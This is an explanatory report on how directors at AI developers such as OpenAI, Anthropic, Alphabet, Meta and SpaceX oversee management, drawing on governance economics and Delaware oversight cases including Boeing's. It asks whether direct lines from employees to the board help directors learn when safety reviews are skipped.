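# Board Oversight of Management at AI Developers, and Direct Lines Between Directors and Employees

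## What boards do, and who governs the main AI developers

Board oversight is the work a company's directors do to watch, question and sometimes overrule the executives who run it. At companies that build advanced AI, those executives decide when to release a new model and how much safety testing to finish first, so a mistake can hurt people who have no connection with the company. Directors leave most of these decisions to the executives, and learn about the results mostly from those same executives. Direct lines between directors and employees, such as an internal audit team or a hotline that goes to a board committee, are supposed to give directors another source of information.

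### Stockholders, directors, management and employees

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors, who together form the board. The directors choose the chief executive. The chief executive and the other senior executives, together called management, run the company and hire everyone else. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in a 2023 post about its own governance that, by default, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. An employee who thinks a launch is unsafe has none of these rights just by working there, and a member of the public whom the launch might harm has none either.

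A board acts by vote. A single director, even the chair, normally has no authority to give an engineer orders. Together the directors can dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did with Sam Altman in November 2023. They also approve decisions too large to leave to management, such as mergers, new share issues and top executives' pay. OpenAI's board voted unanimously for the company's 2025 reorganization, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The board of SpaceX, the rocket company that bought Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, granted Musk a billion restricted shares that vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and a million people live on Mars. The grant appears in SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus for its June 2026 public offering.

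Management is responsible for nearly everything else, including research plans, hiring, the training and testing of models and, usually, the decision to launch one. The SpaceX prospectus describes the standard division, in which the board oversees the company's risks while management assesses them and builds the controls. The board therefore has to judge how well management handles risks that management itself measures.

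Some directors are also executives of the company, as Altman is at OpenAI and Musk at SpaceX. The rest are outside directors, and most of them serve part-time. Among OpenAI's newer directors, David Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince runs the financial company BNY, as the OpenAI Foundation noted when it announced them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lets its directors sit on up to four public company boards, including its own, according to its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), which stockholders receive before their annual vote.

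An independent director is not an executive and has no material tie to the company or its management. Stock exchanges apply their own versions of this test, and people who have a long history with the chief executive can pass it. SpaceX's board counted Ira Ehrenpreis as independent under Nasdaq's rules although he sits on the board of Tesla, which Musk runs. Days after listing, SpaceX added Roelof Botha as an independent director and audit committee member. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026) noted that Botha had been PayPal's chief financial officer when Musk was its chief executive. The board did not list Antonio Gracias as independent. His investment firm leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under contracts worth about $20 billion.

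The full board meets only occasionally, so it assigns particular subjects to committees, small groups of directors who examine them more closely and report back. An audit committee, for instance, oversees the accounts and the auditors. SpaceX's *Audit Committee Charter* (2026) requires at least four meetings a year and lets the committee hire its own lawyers and experts at the company's expense.

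All directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to make decisions with care and to put the company and its stockholders ahead of themselves. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit form that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. This widens what directors may consider but, as Anthropic conceded in its 2023 post, does not make them answerable to anyone new, since the public still cannot vote them out. A nonprofit has no stockholders, and its directors must serve its charitable mission. Where a nonprofit controls a business, as at OpenAI, the nonprofit's board does much of what stockholders would otherwise do.

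### A working test of active oversight

In this report, active oversight means that directors get information that management did not select, can ask for more, and can and do change decisions. A board that only listens to a presentation each quarter oversees management in some sense, but not actively.

A hypothetical case shows why all of this must be true at once. A developer has a rule against releasing any model before an internal team finishes a safety review. Under pressure from a competitor's release, management launches a model without the review, and the reviewers know it.

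The directors may never hear about it. Their quarterly papers accurately describe a model that launched on schedule, with strong test scores and good early sales. The directors have the right to demand the review file and the votes to withdraw the model, but they have no reason to do either.

Suppose one reviewer's email now reaches a director. The line from staff to board has worked, because management did not select this information. The director asks for the file and an hour with the team. The company's lawyers reply that management will prepare a summary, which arrives five weeks later and mentions "some outstanding items". The director still cannot tell whether the missing tests covered serious dangers or were a formality, and few boards would act against a chief executive because of one email.

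In other cases, the directors get all the information, including the file, the interviews and a plain account of what the team never did, but leave the launch as it is. They may be unable to change it. If the chief executive controls the votes that elect them, they can lose their seats for trying. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), the board can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded. The directors may also be unwilling to act, because withdrawing the model would reduce revenue and embarrass a chief executive whom they chose and like.

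A board's willingness to overrule management is the hardest thing here to judge from outside. Outsiders can at least look for rights of access in charters and policies, but willingness shows only when the board and management disagree, and companies seldom publicize that. When a model stays on sale, outsiders can't tell whether the board studied the evidence and agreed with management for good reasons or simply gave in.

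### Who can replace the directors

OpenAI has two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and one for OpenAI Group, the PBC that runs the business. The Foundation controls the Group and has the right to appoint all of its directors and replace them at any time, although it owned only 26% of the Group when the structure took effect in October 2025. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, says that only the Foundation can appoint Group directors but that its right to remove them is not exclusive.

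The two OpenAI boards that oversee management, the Foundation's and the Group's, are made up of mostly the same people. Under the 2025 plan, every Foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board, except for Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and attends Group meetings as a non-voting observer. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined its board and the SSC later, is also a non-voting observer at the Group. This gives Kolter and Christiano some distance from the business.

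Anthropic went public on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The offering and a private placement alongside it raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The new stockholders got very little control. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, holds a single share that elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold another single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Buyers of ordinary stock share the remaining 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Employees other than the founders also have a share class, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire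 The CEO?* reports that it votes only on limited matters.

Because one holder can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from some rules on director independence, an exemption Anthropic is using. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* found that Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, its board chair and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would sit on the committee for nominations and corporate governance. The trust's majority limits how much this matters, but it is still odd for an executive to sit on that committee in a structure meant to keep management in check.

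At Meta and SpaceX, the person the board oversees also controls its election. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chairman, has more than 61% of the votes but about 14% of the economic interest. Those figures come from *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a proposal by stockholders who want to end the arrangement, posted on the website of the investor network PRI. Meta's directors could lawfully vote to stop a launch that Zuckerberg wanted, but he could then replace them at the next annual election.

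SpaceX's Class B stock carries ten votes a share, and its holders elect 51% of the directors on their own, according to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk was to hold about 92% of that class and about 82% of all votes after the offering. Under the charter, only a majority of the Class B vote can remove him from the board or from his leadership positions. SpaceX's directors therefore cannot use a board's most basic power, dismissing the chief executive, unless Musk agrees.

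Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have slightly more than half the votes and both sit on the board, but neither is an executive officer in charge of the company. Sundar Pichai is the chief executive, and John Hennessy, an independent director, chairs the board. Microsoft has one vote per share and no controlling stockholder. It has a large stake in OpenAI, but that stake does not give it the right to choose OpenAI's directors.

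| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the directors | Who holds voting control | Board committee with safety in its remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit parent; not listed | The Foundation appoints all Group directors | The Foundation, through special rights | Yes: the SSC, at the Foundation |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed since November 2026 | The LTBT elects four of seven; stockholders elect three | The LTBT for the board majority; the co-founders, with 50.1%, for general matters | Yes: safety and risk committee |
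| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Part of a listed corporation | Alphabet's stockholders, yearly | Page and Brin, about 53% | None named for AI safety; a risk and compliance committee covers operational and legal risk |
| Meta | Listed corporation | Stockholders, yearly | Zuckerberg, more than 61% | None named for AI safety; committees cover product compliance and strategic risk |
| Microsoft | Listed corporation | Stockholders, yearly | No single holder | As of 2024, a public policy committee covered responsible AI |
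| SpaceX (includes xAI) | Listed Texas corporation | Class B holders elect 51%; all voting stockholders elect the rest | Musk, about 82% | None named for AI safety; the audit committee covers AI as a risk |

### What the committees cover

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have a board committee with "safety" in its name. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee covers safety and security practices across the organization and can halt a release. Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members at the time of its October 2026 filing: Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Both companies have directors with a specific duty to ask about a skipped review, though at least one of them, Narasimhan, also runs a very large company.

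At the other developers, safety has to be covered under a broader category of risk. SpaceX's audit committee oversees risk management "including data privacy, data security and artificial intelligence", and its charter does not contain the word "safety". Alphabet set up its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 to take on legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. A dangerous model could count as any of these, but the company's summary of committee duties does not list AI safety. Boardroom Alpha, which tracks company ballots, lists a stockholder proposal on board oversight of AI among those at Alphabet's June 2026 meeting. The board opposed every stockholder proposal, and none passed.

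In a letter that opens Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, describes the board's work on AI strategy and infrastructure as "active oversight". He lists investments in talent, the development of frontier models and the expansion of computing capacity. Kimmitt also says that directors "engaged actively with management". They may well have, but they could have done so and still learned everything they knew about the models from the executives building them.

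## Why a board with full legal power may still depend on management

Directors rely on executives partly by design, because part-time directors cannot run a large company themselves. The difficulty is keeping some control over the executives without doing their jobs for them.

Fama and Jensen's influential paper *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983) divides a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and checking the results and setting rewards. Proposing and carrying out make up "decision management", while approving and checking make up "decision control". Where managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, Fama and Jensen expected organizations to assign management and control to different people, with a board at the top of decision control. In a model launch, executives propose a date and ship the product. The board approves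 the plan if someone asks it to, and later judges how the launch went.

This kind of control is hard because much of the important knowledge in a large company is what Fama and Jensen call specific information, detailed knowledge that is difficult to pass from one person to another. An engineer who has spent a month testing a model may know which failures were flukes and which kept recurring, but a two-page summary for directors will leave most of that out.

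Fama and Jensen expected a board to hear from more people than the chief executive. Several top managers would sit on it and report on one another, and directors would also ask managers further down about the people at the top. Colleagues learn a lot about each other by working together, and a board can get that information from them with little effort. Top managers on the board could speak fairly freely because, in effect, only the board could dismiss them. University trustees, mostly donors with no expertise in teaching or research, relied on reports from faculty senates and appointments committees, and on reviews by outside academics. The theory therefore included something like a direct line from the start, though an engineer who contacts a director today has much less protection than a manager with a board seat.

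The theory also relied on the threat of takeover, which several AI developers do not face. If the board of an ordinary listed company fails, a bidder can buy the stock and replace the directors. Fama and Jensen thought this threat made it safe for boards to consist of insiders and outsiders whom the insiders had picked. No bidder can replace the directors this way at Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic, where buying the ordinary stock does not bring control of the board. Nonprofits face no takeovers either, and Fama and Jensen observed that their boards generally have few if any voting insiders. Altman, however, is a voting insider on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit.

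A bigger problem with applying this theory to safety is that Fama and Jensen judged a structure by whether the organizations that use it survive. A developer with a weak board could survive, and make a great deal of money, while its models harmed other people.

The legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg reached a similar division of labor, starting from the law. American statutes of the time told boards to manage the business, but part-time directors did not do this. In *The Structure of the Corporation* (1976), Eisenberg argued that the board's main job should be to monitor management by choosing the chief executive, judging the results and finding a replacement if they are poor. This "monitoring board" needed directors who were independent of the executives and objective information about the executives' performance, and independence is much easier to write into a rule.

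### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model this dependence mathematically. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which in their model depends on who has the information. Their first example is a board of directors and its management.

In the model, there are several possible projects, which all look alike at the start. Management puts effort into finding out what each one is worth, and succeeds with probability e. The board can investigate too, and succeeds with probability E. Some projects would turn out so badly that neither side wants to choose without knowing what the projects are worth.

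If the board learns the facts, it chooses the project it prefers, whatever management recommends. If only management learns them, management proposes the project it prefers, and the board accepts because it expects to gain something from that project and nothing from refusing. If neither learns the facts, no project goes ahead.

Let a be the probability that management's favorite is also the board's. In the simplest version, the board's favorite is worth 1 to the board, and management's favorite is worth 0 to the board when it is a different project. Before counting the cost of anyone's effort, the board's expected payoff is:

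E + (1 − E)ea

E covers the cases in which the board knows the facts and gets what it wants. The rest covers the cases in which the board does not know the facts (1 − E), management does (e), and management wants the same thing as the board (a).

Suppose the board has a 10% chance of learning the facts for itself, management has a 90% chance, and the two agree 60% of the time. Management's choice then prevails in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, even though the board has the legal right to overrule it. The board's payoff is 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.586. In 32% of cases, the board approves a project it would have rejected for a better one had it known the facts.

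If a direct line to staff raises the board's chance of learning the facts to 30%, management's choice decides 63% of cases and the board's payoff rises to 0.678.

The gain may not last, because management has less reason to search if the board is more likely to overrule it. If e falls to about 0.68, the board's payoff returns to its original level. Aghion and Tirole do not specify how fast effort falls. For example, if it falls in proportion to the chance that the board stays uninformed, which drops from 90% to 70%, e drops from 0.9 to 0.7 and nearly all the gain disappears.

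| Situation | E | e | Board's choice decides | Management's choice decides | Nothing goes ahead | Board's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct line | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% | 0.586 |
| Direct line, same effort by management | 0.3 | 0.9 | 30% | 63% | 7% | 0.678 |
| Direct line, less effort | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% | 49% | 21% | 0.594 |
| Direct line, much less effort | 0.3 | 0.6 | 30% | 42% | 28% | 0.552 |

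These numbers are only illustrative, and real ones would be hard to get. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a superior overrules subordinates, but warn that the count leaves out proposals that subordinates never made because they had no chance of approval. A board that never overrules its chief executive may therefore be powerless, or it may be so strong that the chief executive proposes only what it will accept.

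Whether a better-informed board discourages management depends on what the board is trying to learn. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with situations where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement or tax evasion. In those situations, closer checking makes people behave better. Launching a model without a required safety review is much more like embezzlement than like a search for good projects. Executives might become less inventive if directors used their contacts among staff to second-guess which research to fund, but not because a director might find out that they skipped a safety review.

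The model also assumes that an uninformed board would rather have management's project than none. That is often reasonable for a new office or an acquisition, but much less so for releasing a dangerous AI model. Suppose a launch the board would have rejected causes it a loss of L, instead of being worth 0. With a at 0.6, an uninformed board should approve a launch only if 0.6 is greater than 0.4 × L, so it should refuse if the loss could be more than one and a half times the benefit of the best outcome.

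A board can also get information by refusing to approve a project. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the possible projects would leave the board worse off than doing nothing, the board can withhold approval until management shows that its proposal isn't that one. This works only for "hard" information, which the board can verify once it has it. A test report with the raw results attached can be hard information. An executive's assurance that the team is comfortable with the launch is soft information, and the board can't verify it by asking for more assurances.

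Several ordinary conditions push a board back towards approving whatever it is shown. A board with too many matters to follow learns little about each. When a product will soon be out of date, every week of investigation shortens the time it can earn money, so the board makes only a cursory check. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. In a larger group, each member may leave the investigating to the others, although the group sometimes learns more in total.

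### Stricter boards can hear less

Management can also withhold what it already knows. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains from helping the superior learn only if the superior's choice is more likely to suit the subordinate than the subordinate's own search is to succeed. In the earlier example, management's own search succeeds 90% of the time. If the board's preferred option suits management 60% of the time, management does better by telling the board nothing.

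In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) start from the fact that directors both advise and monitor the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information with the board gets better advice but also closer monitoring. Independent directors are tougher monitors, so the chief executive may be reluctant to share information with them. A stricter board can therefore know less than a friendly one, and Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can be the best choice.

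Suppose early tests suggest that a new model gives useful help with something dangerous, and nobody yet knows whether the fix will take a week or six months. A chief executive who trusts the directors might tell them that evening and ask what they would do, but one who expects them to halt the launch might wait until the engineers are sure, and by then the company has announced a release date.

For a company whose mistakes can hurt outsiders, a friendly board has a serious drawback, because it may hear about a problem early and then do nothing. The theory shows that strictness has a downside, but it doesn't show that boards should be lenient.

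Later work suggests that how friendly a board should be depends partly on whether it can commit itself in advance. Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2016), in *Biased Boards*, modeled a board that advises and monitors a chief executive on an investment. A somewhat friendly board worked best when the chief executive had a large information advantage and the board could not commit itself. If the board could commit, the best board counteracted the chief executive's biases. At an AI developer, a commitment might be a written rule that executives who conceal a safety problem will lose pay, but those who report one early will not. The chief executive would have to believe that the directors would keep to the rule under pressure.

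If a safety engineer has a direct line to a director, the board can learn things that the chief executive doesn't report. But the chief executive will know that the line exists, and may respond by saying less in board meetings.

Rough arithmetic shows how large that response would have to be. Suppose the chief executive tells the board about half of all serious problems, and the new line independently brings in 30% of them. The board now hears about 65%. It would end up worse informed than before only if the chief executive's share fell from 50% to below about 29%. That is a big drop, but it could happen if the chief executive sees the line as a declaration of distrust.

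A direct line between employees and directors could also make a chief executive more open. An executive who expects the directors to hear news from someone else gains less by withholding it, and the silence looks worse afterwards. Many executives in that position would rather report the news first, in their own words. This works only if the line is effective enough to concern the executive, since a hotline that nobody uses gives them no reason to change.

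A more serious danger is that management will restrict what employees know. An executive who fears contact between staff and directors can shrink the group that sees test results, move discussions from documents to phone calls, or split a project so that no one outside the top team understands all of it. Employees could still contact directors but would have less and less to tell them. Even with a good line to the board, staff can report that testing stopped early but usually can't say what the chief executive promised an investor, so the board still needs the chief executive to be candid about such promises.

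Directors can reduce these drawbacks by being predictable. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who preserve their subordinates' initiative by building a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, although this takes patience and repeated dealings. Internal audit has a similar advantage because it tests controls on a regular schedule, so a visit from the auditors does not imply that anyone has complained. A direct line to employees probably avoids most of the trade-off when it carries facts about whether the company followed its own safety rules, but probably creates it when directors use the line to collect opinions about the chief executive.

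### What happened when the law added outside directors

If information matters this much, outside directors should do more good at companies that are easy to understand. This is hard to test because companies choose their own boards, and a company may add outsiders because it is in trouble. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) got around this problem in *When are outside directors effective?* by using a change in the rules.

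The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, and the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq then required independent majorities on whole boards. Companies that already met the rules did not have to change their boards, while the others had to bring in outsiders whether or not they wanted them. Researchers could estimate the effect of the extra outsiders by comparing the two groups.

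These figures come from a 2007 draft of the study by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, and the published ones may differ. In 2000, 36% of the companies in the sample did not meet the audit committee rule. Over the next five years, they raised the share of outsiders on their boards by about 11 percentage points more than the other companies. Across the whole sample, the share of companies with an independent majority on the board rose from roughly 76% to 94%.

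Duchin and colleagues measured how hard a company was for outsiders to understand by looking at the stock analysts who forecast its earnings. They treated a company as hard to understand when few analysts followed it, when forecasts missed by a lot, and when analysts disagreed with one another.

On average, adding outside directors made no clear difference to performance, because it helped some companies and hurt others. Where outside directors could easily get information about the company, a rise of ten percentage points in their share of the board increased the return on assets by 2.9 percentage points and Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets, by 19%. Where information was hard to get, the same rise cut the return on assets by 3.9 percentage points and Tobin's Q by 31%. The pattern held for all three measures of how hard information was to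 get, though one of the nine pairings of an information measure with a performance measure fell short of statistical significance.

The sizes of these effects are hard to believe. The average board had ten members, so a rise of ten percentage points means about one more outsider, and one part-time director seems unlikely to change a company's value by a fifth or a third. The method also assumes that failing to meet the rule in 2000 affected later performance only through the board, which is doubtful for a period that included a stock market crash and many other new regulations. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the published article reports the same direction and the theory predicts it.

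Evidence from Japan suggests that outside directors can help even when a company did not want them. A 2014 revision of the Companies Act required listed companies, half of which had no outside directors, to have at least one. Tsukioka (2018), in *Does the mandatory adoption of outside directors improve firm performance?*, found that profitability rose significantly at companies that added one because of the law, compared with those that had done so voluntarily. Adding a first outsider to a board of insiders may well help more than adding an eighth outsider to a board of ten.

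Outside directors' access to information can also change. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2013), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, also studied a rule that forced some companies to add independent directors. The gap between what insiders and outsiders knew changed at those companies, which suggests that a company can adjust its transparency to suit its board. A company may therefore be able to remove some of the difficulty that outside directors face.

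All of these studies measure money or transparency to investors. A board that delayed a profitable but dangerous product would count as a failure by the standards of Duchin and colleagues. Their result is only indirectly relevant to AI safety, because it shows that how effective outside directors are depends on what they can find out.

### Is information unusually costly at AI developers?

There is a good case that boards depend on management more at AI developers than at most other companies. A director of a supermarket chain can visit a shop and read the accounts, but judging whether a new model could help someone build a weapon takes technical knowledge that most directors lack. Even the people who trained the model may disagree about what a test result means. The pace of releases adds to the problem. When a competitor's release can make a model look dated within months, a three-week delay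 for board review takes up a noticeable part of the product's life. Aghion and Tirole expect only a cursory check in that situation.

Secrecy also makes it harder for directors to get information without relying on management. Developers guard their methods from rivals, often by limiting which employees can see a project. A director who hears a worrying rumor may have trouble finding anyone outside the project who can confirm it, and the people working on the project report to the executives who want to launch it.

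Executives may also influence how hard the company is to understand. Baldenius and Meng (2010), in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, argue that chief executives may be able to entrench themselves by choosing complex projects that increase their information advantage. Even if AI companies don't build complicated models to entrench their executives, smaller choices would have much the same effect, such as spreading safety decisions over several informal groups instead of naming one person who signs off.

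Some directors, however, know far more than others to begin with. At OpenAI, Christiano and Kolter, who is a machine learning professor, can read an evaluation report without help. AI development also leaves a detailed record, because tests produce scores and transcripts, and employees argue about them in writing. Much of this record is what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which a director could check within days with the help of an independent expert.

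The measure that Duchin and colleagues used doesn't settle how easy AI developers are to understand. Many analysts follow Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, so by that measure these companies would probably count as easy to understand. But analysts forecast earnings, and they can predict next quarter's revenue to the nearest percent without knowing whether anyone finished the safety tests on the latest model.

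How hard it is for a board to get an answer therefore seems to depend more on the question than on the company. It is hard to determine whether a model is dangerous, and for some models even the best-informed board will have to rely on other people's judgment. Directors can usually find out easily whether the company did what its own policy requires. For example, a director who doesn't understand how a model works can still learn that its testers asked for two more weeks and didn't get them, as long as one of the testers can tell the director.

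## What the law requires directors to find out and to be told

The law seldom punishes directors for failing to ask whether testing was finished. Delaware courts require them to have some way of learning about serious problems, but hold them liable only for bad-faith failures. Two statutes, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act for accounting and California's SB 53 for AI safety, require a channel for certain employee reports to reach directors.

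Delaware's rules cover OpenAI Group, Anthropic and Alphabet, which are Delaware corporations. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas and Microsoft in Washington, so Delaware decisions do not bind their directors, although courts in other states often consult those decisions.

### The duty to have a reporting system

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), a case about price fixing by employees of an equipment manufacturer, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors could trust employees to obey the law until something gave them reason for suspicion. But in *Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for company disputes, concluded that directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system that brings legal problems to their attention. The health care company Caremark had pleaded guilty to mail fraud over its payments to doctors and had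 paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Allen approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, and he wrote that a claim that directors had failed in this duty was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and set out two ways to breach the duty. Directors breach it if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, which leaves them ignorant of problems that need their attention. Either way, they are liable only if they know they are failing to do their job. The directors in *Stone* won because their bank, AmSouth, had a compliance program that reported to the board, even though the bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions.

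Many company charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. Delaware law allows this even for gross negligence, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. *Stone* classed oversight failures as disloyalty, so directors can be personally liable for them, and courts therefore keep the standard hard to meet. A director who forgets to ask about a safety review is careless, but she acts in bad faith if she avoids asking because she would rather not know. A stockholder will have trouble proving her reason for not asking.

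Stockholders also face a procedural obstacle. An oversight claim belongs to the company, so a stockholder brings it on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. The stockholder must first ask the board to sue, unless at least half the directors could not judge the request impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. Most cases therefore depend on whether the complaint, filed before any witness has testified, describes facts that point to bad faith. Stockholders usually look for those facts in board minutes and papers, which they can demand from the company beforehand. If the minutes never mention a subject, a court may infer that the board never discussed it.

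The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) followed a 2015 listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries that investigators linked to three deaths. Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule that management should keep directors informed about it. Managers had received alarming test results, but the minutes contained no sign that they had told the board, and the court relied on that absence.

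Blue Bell answered that government inspectors visited its plants and that executives regularly discussed operations with the directors. The court did not think this was enough, because food safety is "mission critical" for a company that sells only ice cream, and the board needed its own way of monitoring it. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* (2019) pointed out that the court let the claim proceed while acknowledging how hard the standard is to meet.

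### What reached Boeing's board

Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, new flight-control software pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let stockholders pursue an oversight claim against the directors, largely because of omissions from the board's papers.

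Before the crashes, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk but concentrated on finance. The full board did not discuss safety regularly, and no rule required executives to report on it. When they chose to report, they mostly gave the directors good news or business strategy.

Employees had complained to managers about the safety of the 737 MAX, but Boeing had no channel for passing such complaints to the board. Its internal safety review groups also reported to management. An engineer could therefore follow every company procedure for reporting a safety problem without any director learning of it.

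After the first crash, the directors heard about it mainly from the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who assured them that the plane was safe. The board didn't hold a call about the crash until more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, the directors considered their own investigation but decided to wait for the regulators to finish.

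At this stage of a case, a judge must assume that the stockholders' factual allegations are true and draw reasonable inferences in their favor. Zurn inferred that the board had no system for monitoring safety and then ignored the warning of the first crash, so the stockholders had described both kinds of breach. She found evidence of bad faith partly in remarks by David Calhoun, a director who later became chief executive. He had told reporters that the board responded quickly to the first crash. The records did not support this, and Zurn took his remarks as a sign that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

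The directors objected in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that Zurn had only a partial record, without the complete transcripts of Calhoun's remarks. The parties settled in November 2021, so no trial tested her inferences. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to reforms that included an independent Aerospace Safety Committee, regular safety reports to the board and at least three directors with relevant expertise.

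On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to make a repair and never put them back. They made no record of the removal, and nobody inspected the plug afterwards. The plane landed safely. Stockholders sued Boeing's directors again after the accident.

Zurn, by then a justice of the state's supreme court, returned to the Delaware Court of Chancery to decide the second case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), and dismissed it. Boeing's board now discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and the safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Its reports covered defective parts from suppliers, repairs, debris left in planes, missing tools and an inexperienced workforce. The stockholders listed warnings from these reports over 95 pages of their complaint.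 Zurn replied that the reports showed a board paying attention, and that most of the warnings concerned ordinary business risks or had no connection with the missing bolts.

Zurn's treatment of false certifications is less reassuring. Boeing employees sometimes stamped a manufacturing step as correctly completed when it was not. Management told directors that the rate of false stamps had stayed steady from 2021 to 2023 and that its efforts had not yet meaningfully improved it. Zurn nevertheless concluded that management was working on the problem, partly because the reports "did not disclose a need for board action".

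Management wrote those reports. When an executive presents a problem alongside training programs and corrective plans, it looks like something directors can leave alone, and their inaction becomes easier to defend in court. A board can satisfy Delaware law this way and still fail this report's test of active oversight, because management may have selected everything the directors saw.

A good argument for Zurn's caution is that directors would have a reason to ask for fewer papers if any worrying page could become evidence of disloyalty. She also would not hold directors responsible for problems just because the company had promised them a channel for hearing about those problems. The board received updates on Speak Up, Boeing's confidential channel for safety concerns, and learned that the number of reports had fallen in 2023. The stockholders described individual employees who said that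 Boeing had retaliated against them. Zurn set these accounts aside because the complaint did not allege that the board knew of them, or that it had acted in bad faith by failing to set up a system that would have informed it.

Sullivan & Cromwell represented the defendants. Three of its partners, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, noted that the dismissal was "with prejudice", meaning that these stockholders cannot bring the same claims again.

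*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes that corporate law require every AI startup to have a board-level safety committee. Such a rule would prevent the situation at Boeing in 2018, when no director had the job of asking about safety. By 2024 Boeing had a safety committee of independent directors with technical or safety expertise. It met often but still learned about the factory mainly from management, which suggests that the rule would not do much more by itself. The committee may have prevented other failures, which would not appear in a court case about one that happened.

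### Risks that no law regulates

The doctrine's biggest gap for AI is its treatment of risks that are serious but legal. Delaware courts distinguish a board's oversight of legal compliance from its oversight of business risk. Directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, but they have wide discretion over which lawful risks to take and how much to spend on reducing them.

Zurn's 2026 opinion cites *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), a case that closely resembles the misuse of an AI model. Hackers had broken into the software company SolarWinds and used one of its updates to reach its customers. The Court of Chancery treated how much effort a company puts into preventing crimes by outsiders as a business decision, unless a statute or regulation requires something specific. By that reasoning, a board that decided to spend little on stopping criminals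 from using its model would probably be safe from an oversight claim if no law required more.

The distinction between legal and business risk is not absolute. The judge in *Bingle* could imagine an extreme case of bad faith in which directors would be liable for ignoring a business risk, although no Delaware court had yet found one. Courts also describe a red flag as a sign that the company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", which would include a catastrophe caused by a lawful product. Still, a stockholder would need to show that the directors knew how serious the danger was and consciously did nothing.

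Lawyers often describe the duty more broadly than courts enforce it. Holly Gregory of the law firm Sidley Austin wrote in 2023 that a board's oversight obligations extend to its company's use of AI. That is sound advice, but directors who ignored it would not necessarily have to pay anyone, and the stockholders who can sue them may have profited from the risk.

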